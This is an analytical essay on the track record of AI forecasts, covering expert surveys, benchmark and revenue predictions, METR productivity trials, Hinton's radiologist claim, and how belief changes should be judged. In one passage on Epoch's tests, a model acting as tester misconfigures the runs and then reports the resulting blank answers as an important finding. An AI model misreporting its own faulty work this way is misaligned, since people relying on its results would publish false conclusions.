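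The four questions are not independent tests, however, because language models improved faster than people expected, which pushed every answer in the same direction. The experts may also just have had more recent information. When the superforecasters first answered, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had reached 50% at about that time, and Steinhardt suggests that more of the experts had heard about it. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament.

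The climate questions suggest that experts may have scored better on AI because they were more optimistic about new technology. The median expert forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual total was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields were more optimistic than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it wasn't. If experts simply tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, their better scores on four AI questions are weak evidence that they knew more.

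### One year ahead, in 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how far AI would progress by the end of that year. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
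|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the score of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
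| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than those of 2021, and one of the misses was an overestimate. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. Forecasters who took these results into account had less far to extrapolate.

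People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their short-term predictions than those who expected it later. A good short-term record therefore may not show whose long-term view to trust.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The companies' actual annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they assumed revenue would double or triple each year. Even tripling the correct figure would have produced too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

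In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published numerical forecasts and ten qualitative predictions about AI for the year. By early March, its forecast of how long a software task AI could complete looked clearly too low, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The blog had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year, that prediction seemed to have failed too, although on a closer look the case was ambiguous.

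### When machines will match people at everything

The research group AI Impacts has several times surveyed researchers who published at leading machine learning conferences. It asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance of each.

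| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed over the six years in which BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out. It then moved 13 years closer in a little over one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2022, so this doesn't directly show people changing their minds. But these surveys used similar wording and sampled similar kinds of researchers, so they are much better evidence of a shift than the surveys on language understanding.

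The last column is a reason not to take any of these dates literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet the 2023 respondents put the date for all occupations 69 years after the date for all tasks. When asked about occupations, they were probably thinking about something different, such as the slowest job to automate or how long society would take to accept the change.

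Nobody can score the dates in the table yet, but the surveys also asked about nearer milestones. In 2016 respondents gave AI even odds of writing a good high school essay by 2026, and chatbots were doing it by 2023. In 2023 respondents thought AI would not have even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, for more than 20 years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, and he and Tristan Buckmaster announced their AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A forecast of even odds by the late 2040s implies only a small chance of success by 2026.

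The most useful newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. It repeatedly surveys the same computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public, so it can show how individuals change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants predicted how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

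In the spring survey, LEAP also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as an affordable system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert's central date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

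Combining the two expert answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The 50% date is later than the AI Impacts date of 2047, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and so should be easier to meet. This may be because LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers.

One of LEAP's short-term forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. On 20 April 2026, the best model managed tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3.1 hours, most of the increase that the panel had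 expected by the end of the year.

LEAP's wording has caused confusion too. One early question asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. A panellist who was sure that a quarter of her colleagues would choose the fastest description should answer 25%, even if she was certain they would be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as probabilities and reworded its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

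### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed. Soon after Hinton spoke in 2016, programs were matching specialists on some narrow tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. But in 2021 no program could do a radiologist's work across the full range of scans and conditions. Demand for radiologists grew, and their pay rose. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had increased by 55% since 2016, and that year American training programmes offered a record number of places, about 1,200.

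Hinton was wrong partly because he misjudged what radiologists do. A study of radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other tasks, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the interpretation, each radiologist could handle about 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.6 times as many patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that factor, and cheaper, faster scans encourage doctors to order more.

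He told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes what he got right. But anyone whose prediction comes true late, or hasn't come true yet, can say that only the timing was wrong, and a student choosing a career in 2016 needed to know the timing.

### Experienced programmers

METR found a similar error over a much shorter period. Between February and June 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

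Beforehand, METR asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result. The economists expected AI to cut the time per task by 39%, the machine learning experts by 38%, and the programmers themselves by 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the programmers still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

The experts' prediction clearly failed, because they were forecasting the size of a measured effect and got its direction wrong. The trial does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. The sample was small, the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and people who have worked on the same code for years have less to gain from a tool that is new to it.

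A follow-up that began in August 2025 covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many programmers did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated in its February update that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so it is possible that AI made no difference to the time per task in either group.

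Both estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for four of them and make no difference to the other six. If he submits only those six, the trial will show no benefit, although AI would save him 20% of his time overall. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged other people from taking part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed up programmers substantially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

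Asking people is easier but less reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work, as distinct from its speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to the project. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when programmers in the earlier trial wrongly believed that AI was saving them time.

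METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about that trial. The researchers looked at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. The researchers could see the public output of two of these people and were confident that both had exaggerated.

In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of programmers choosing their tasks by giving everyone the same one. Each person spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using one of two models assigned at random. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot shows how much the models had improved, but it does not show whether the experts' prediction of a 38% or 39% time saving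 would be right today.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

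### Fast-rising scores and actual work

Scores on two newer benchmarks have risen quickly. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though this model could use tools.

A rise in scores like this is a forecasting error only if someone predicted a smaller one. "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced the test, said models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In July of that year, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% with tools, on only the questions without pictures. The best models without tools ended the year at around 40%, so the prediction was about right with tools and somewhat early without them.

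The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The 15.8% result reflected improvements in both the models and the software for running them as agents. The people who published the 2.5% score did not say it would last, but anyone who took it as a sign that freelancers were safe for years was wrong.

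Strong test results can be a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to one another. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

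Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who missed that mistake would have published a false result, so a person has to check all the work, which uses up part of the time saved.

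Epoch repeated the test in November with the newest models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met the standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer relying on the index would have expected them to be about equally useful for this work.

The result makes the models look worse than they are, because Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that a model masters, models will always fail the remaining tasks. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task. He predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

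### Where the errors fall

Forecasters mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did on questions with definite answers, such as exams and mathematics problems. The largest errors on benchmarks came in 2021 and 2022. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 arrived long before the date by which researchers, in 2023, had given them a 50% chance. By 2025, one-year forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate, though some were too high.

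In the two best-documented predictions about how much AI would help or replace people in a particular job, the forecasters expected too much too soon. Hinton and METR's experts both judged how good the software was at part of the work and paid too little attention to the rest of the job. But two cases are not many, and people remember Hinton's remark partly because it was wrong. Revenue forecasts also go against the pattern. Revenue roughly measures real use, and even forecasters who were unusually bullish about AI predicted only about half of the actual figure for 2025.

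AI experts did better than generalists on the 2022 tournament's AI questions. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But as individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

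The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so their success is weak evidence about AI in particular. On MATH in 2022, the no-change rule would have given 6.9%, even further from the actual 50.3% than the forecasters' 12.7%. Extending trends worked better once a benchmark had some history. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated the 2025 Cybench score partly because they reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. But for revenue, extending the usual trend would still have given a forecast that was far too low.

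The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

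## What a change of mind shows about earlier judgment

Few of the researchers who argued about language models put probabilities on their views, so nobody can score them the way the Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament. These researchers often predicted that a model would fail at a task, reasoning that the task requires understanding and that the model does not understand language. If the model then succeeds, at least one of those two premises must be false, but the success does not show which.

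### Two responses to the same success

The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge still believed that language models lacked reliable common sense, but no longer thought that working out what a pronoun refers to requires it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says it was a mistake to assume that a program must solve the problem the way people do. Hofstadter, by contrast, still thought in 2023 that finding the essence of a situation takes understanding, so when he decided that ChatGPT could do this, he stopped saying that it understood nothing.

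When a model succeeds at a task that was thought to need understanding, it can be reasonable to conclude either that the model understands or that the task doesn't need understanding, depending on which belief someone was surer of beforehand. Suppose a linguist is 95% sure that a model doesn't understand and 60% sure that a task needs understanding, while an engineer is 60% sure of the first and 95% sure of the second. If the two beliefs are independent and the model fails exactly when both are true, each expert should predict a 57% chance of failure (0.95 × 0.6). If the model then succeeds, the linguist should conclude that the task probably doesn't need understanding, and the engineer that the model probably understands.

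| Belief | Linguist before | Linguist after | Engineer before | Engineer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not understand | 95% | 88% | 60% | 7% |
| The task needs understanding | 60% | 7% | 95% | 88% |

The engineer has publicly changed his mind about whether the model understands, while the linguist seems hardly to have changed hers. But they made the same forecast with the same confidence, so they were equally wrong. His reversal and her steadiness are therefore no evidence that she was the better forecaster.

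Doubting a premise is more impressive before the result comes in. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find brute-force ways to pass the Winograd test "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues say both warnings were correct. Hofstadter was only partly right about the method, though, because he expected clever tricks aimed at one narrow kind of sentence, and the systems that passed were general language models with some extra training.

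Another weakness is that the inference works only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. If it means linking words to things outside language, a text-only model may well lack understanding, but it is doubtful that a task done entirely in text requires it. If it means using language correctly in new situations, a new language task obviously requires it, but saying that the model lacks it is just predicting that the model will fail. The inference seems strong when someone uses the first meaning to argue that the model lacks understanding and the second to argue that the task requires it.

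In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Sam Bowman (2021) points out that several papers cited Bender and Koller as if they had shown a flaw in how existing models performed. One used their claim to justify a new technique for training language models, although the technique still gave the models only form. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion under their definition of meaning. But under that definition, a translation program works without meaning even if it has built a rich model of the world from text and uses it to translate, so the conclusion doesn't imply anything about how well the program will translate.

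### How much a belief should move

Changing one's mind is not in itself a fault. A forecaster who gives claims a 10% chance should expect one in ten of them to turn out true. But if she is rational, her estimate now equals the expected value of her estimate after the next piece of evidence. If she expected it to rise on average, she could raise it today.

A forecaster's estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later, but it can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She will almost certainly become surer, but the 1% chance that her estimate will fall to zero balances this. The rule also limits large changes. Someone at 10% has at most a one in nine chance of ever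 reaching 90%, because even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case, a higher chance would push the average above 10%.

Carlsmith admits to breaking the rule himself. He had expected language models to improve fast, but when he used the new ones, "some part of me was still surprised". He already had the information but had not let it affect how he felt, which is a different fault from a failed forecast. Experts who knew how steadily the models were improving but changed their minds only after an evening with ChatGPT may have made the same mistake. Carlsmith thinks that someone in this position should say "oops", since sticking to a bad estimate for the sake of consistency is worse.

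The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that requires no knowledge of what evidence a person saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in belief and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra for each step:

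(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

Since *q* equals *p* on average, the right-hand side averages zero. Someone whose beliefs swing back and forth without becoming more certain will therefore tend to fail the test.

If a claim starts at 10% and events eventually settle it, its uncertainty falls from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to zero. Movement is the squared change in probability. If the answer comes all at once, the movement has a 10% chance of being 0.9² = 0.81 and a 90% chance of being 0.1² = 0.01, so it averages 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09. The total movement has the same average if the answer comes in stages.

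A perfectly rational researcher can jump from 10% to 90%, but only rarely. Her movement is 0.8² = 0.64, while her uncertainty is 0.09 both before and after. Suppose she had a one in nine chance of making that jump and an eight in nine chance of dropping to zero, which would have been a movement of 0.01 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.09. Her average movement is then (0.64 + 8 × 0.01) ÷ 9 = 0.08, which equals the average fall in her uncertainty, 8 × 0.09 ÷ 9 = 0.08, as rational updating requires.

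One dramatic reversal proves very little about the earlier judgment. For claims that start at 10% probability and are later settled, the minimum data Augenblick and Rabin suggest for their main test works out to 34 claims. None of the well-known reversals about language models comes with a record of that many. Each claim must also stay the same throughout, so a move from 10% for GPT-3 to 90% for GPT-4 does not count.

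Where researchers have such records, people tend to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI researchers react the same way, they probably made too much of single conversations with a chatbot, good or bad, and too little of large sets of results.

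### Twenty unlikely claims

Several failed predictions are much stronger evidence against a forecaster than one. Suppose a sceptic in 2019 lists 20 things that language models might do by 2025 and gives each a 10% chance. She should expect about two to come true. If the 20 are independent, the chance that exactly *k* come true is

C(20, *k*) × 0.1*ᵏ* × 0.9²⁰⁻*ᵏ*,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims from 20. Adding this up from *k* = 10 to 20 gives about 0.000007, or seven in a million. If ten came true, it would be far more plausible that her 10% estimates were too low than that she had been unlucky.

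But claims about language models are not independent, because a single cause, such as scaling working better than expected, can make many of them come true together. Suppose she gave scaling a 10% chance of working very well, and gave each claim a 55% chance if it did and a 5% chance if it didn't. Each claim still has a 10% chance overall (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05), but the chance that ten or more come true is now about 7.5%, roughly ten thousand times higher than before. Ten misses would then amount to one mistake about scaling, and events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

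The same reasoning applies to a large group of experts. If a thousand researchers all doubted scaling for the same reasons, we learn little more about expert judgment from their wrong answers than we would from a few.

A common cause is only a partial excuse, because it also means the sceptic should learn quickly. When the first of her claims comes true, she should think it more likely that scaling works and raise her estimate for the next claim from 10% to about 33%. If the first three all come true, she should be 99% sure that scaling works and give each remaining claim about 55%. A researcher who was surprised by GPT-3 in 2020 may have judged well beforehand, but it is harder to defend one who was surprised by GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in turn and kept giving the next advance the same low odds.

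### Whether researchers could have learned to judge

Probabilities like these often come from an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others whose intuition works. They compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests did. People who pick individual stocks lack reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

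Feeling sure of a judgment does not make it reliable. When Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling did not weaken.

AI researchers before 2020 worked in conditions that look poor by this standard. The Winograd challenge, for example, gave slow feedback. No program did much better than chance in the 2016 competition, and in 2018 systems based on BERT still did no better than always giving the most common answer. Then the best score rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November. Anyone who had learned from the challenge's early years that machines could not do this had learned a real pattern, but it stopped holding within about a year.

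Researchers of that period had also seen high scores turn out to depend on cues that gave away the answers. Bowman calls it rational to be extremely sceptical of encouraging results after enough such disappointments. This scepticism served people well when they judged BERT, but it led them to underestimate GPT-3.

Conditions improved after 2020, but unevenly. Scaling laws provided a regular pattern, but Bowman noted in 2021 that they had mostly predicted a model's prediction error rather than its abilities. Feedback became much faster for anyone who used the models, especially after ChatGPT, but published research lagged. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing models of this type from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT. A linguist who kept up with the literature on models' weaknesses was therefore reading about models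 from two or three years earlier. On one version of the Winograd test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a critic who looks for a model's mistakes will always find some, and an enthusiast who looks for brilliant answers will find those too, so both will feel confirmed whether or not the models are improving.

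Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that neither they nor onlookers can easily tell which are which. An engineer who trains models every week gets quick, clear feedback on which changes reduce the error, so her hunch about the next training run deserves some trust, but that doesn't make her hunch about 2040 reliable. A linguist may be a superb judge of sentence structure and have no special insight into what a program will learn from a trillion words. Nobody gets any feedback on whether a text-only model could ever understand, so by this standard nobody can have skilled intuition about it. That is a reason to judge the question by the arguments, which the standard doesn't count against, since Kahneman and Klein were writing about snap judgments and not about conclusions reached by reasoning.

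### Which changes of mind become known

Experts who change their minds get more news coverage than those who don't, which can make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 researchers change their minds about language models, and journalists or podcasters cover 40% of those 50 but only 2% of the other 950. The public then hears from 20 researchers who changed their minds and 19 who didn't, and could easily conclude that half the field had reversed, when only 5% had.

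Experts who changed their minds get attention, and so do prominent holdouts such as Bender, so the record mainly leaves out people with moderate views that changed little or not at all. Some of them may have been right from the start. For example, a researcher who thought in both 2019 and 2023 that models would probably improve a lot has no change of mind to report.

Scientists are similarly selective. Kahneman and Klein observe that researchers who study biases generally find errors more interesting than correct judgments. The record of good foresight is selective too. Hofstadter's 2011 email is public because the test's designers printed it after it had proved right, and they had little reason to print any emails predicting that the test would remain unbeaten for 50 years.

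Selection also affects the evidence about models. As Bowman points out, developers make sure that each new model can still do what the last one did, but people seldom retest it on the tasks the last one failed. People therefore keep citing failures that no longer occur in newer models.

### Opposite diagnoses

Bowman's main complaint about his colleagues is that their efforts to resist hype often led them to understate what the technology could do. His leading example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled programs but not people. The best program's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages. But in 2020 a prize-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also objects to tests made up only of questions that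 a particular model got wrong, because that model scores zero on them however good it is.

He thinks such pessimism is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased.

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, had argued almost the reverse six months earlier. She thinks that experts' characteristic error is optimism, and that it has driven the field's cycles of boom and disappointment. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within about a year. (Driverless cars did arrive, but later. Waymo's now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week.)

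Mitchell traces the optimism to several mistaken assumptions. People take success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. They expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines. They assume intelligence doesn't need a body. And they name tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, after the skills they hope to measure, then take a high score as proof of the skill.

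Parts of her case have held up poorly. She listed holding a conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that had proved hardest for machines, and ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Her point about names has held up better, and it applies to pessimists too. Someone who concludes that a model understands because it passed an "understanding" test is assuming that passing requires understanding, and so is a sceptic who predicts that the model will fail because it doesn't understand. The Winograd designers had to give up that assumption.

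Bowman was also mostly writing about what existing systems could do with language, while Mitchell was mostly writing about how soon machines would match people's abilities in general. The same expert can be too pessimistic about next year's exam scores and too optimistic about replacing radiologists, and the scored forecasts contain errors of both kinds. Neither author measured which is more common. Bowman looked for papers that understated what models could do, and Mitchell collected famous predictions that had failed, so the way each chose examples determined the kind of error they found. A fair count would need forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, including the unremarkable ones that turned out to be right.
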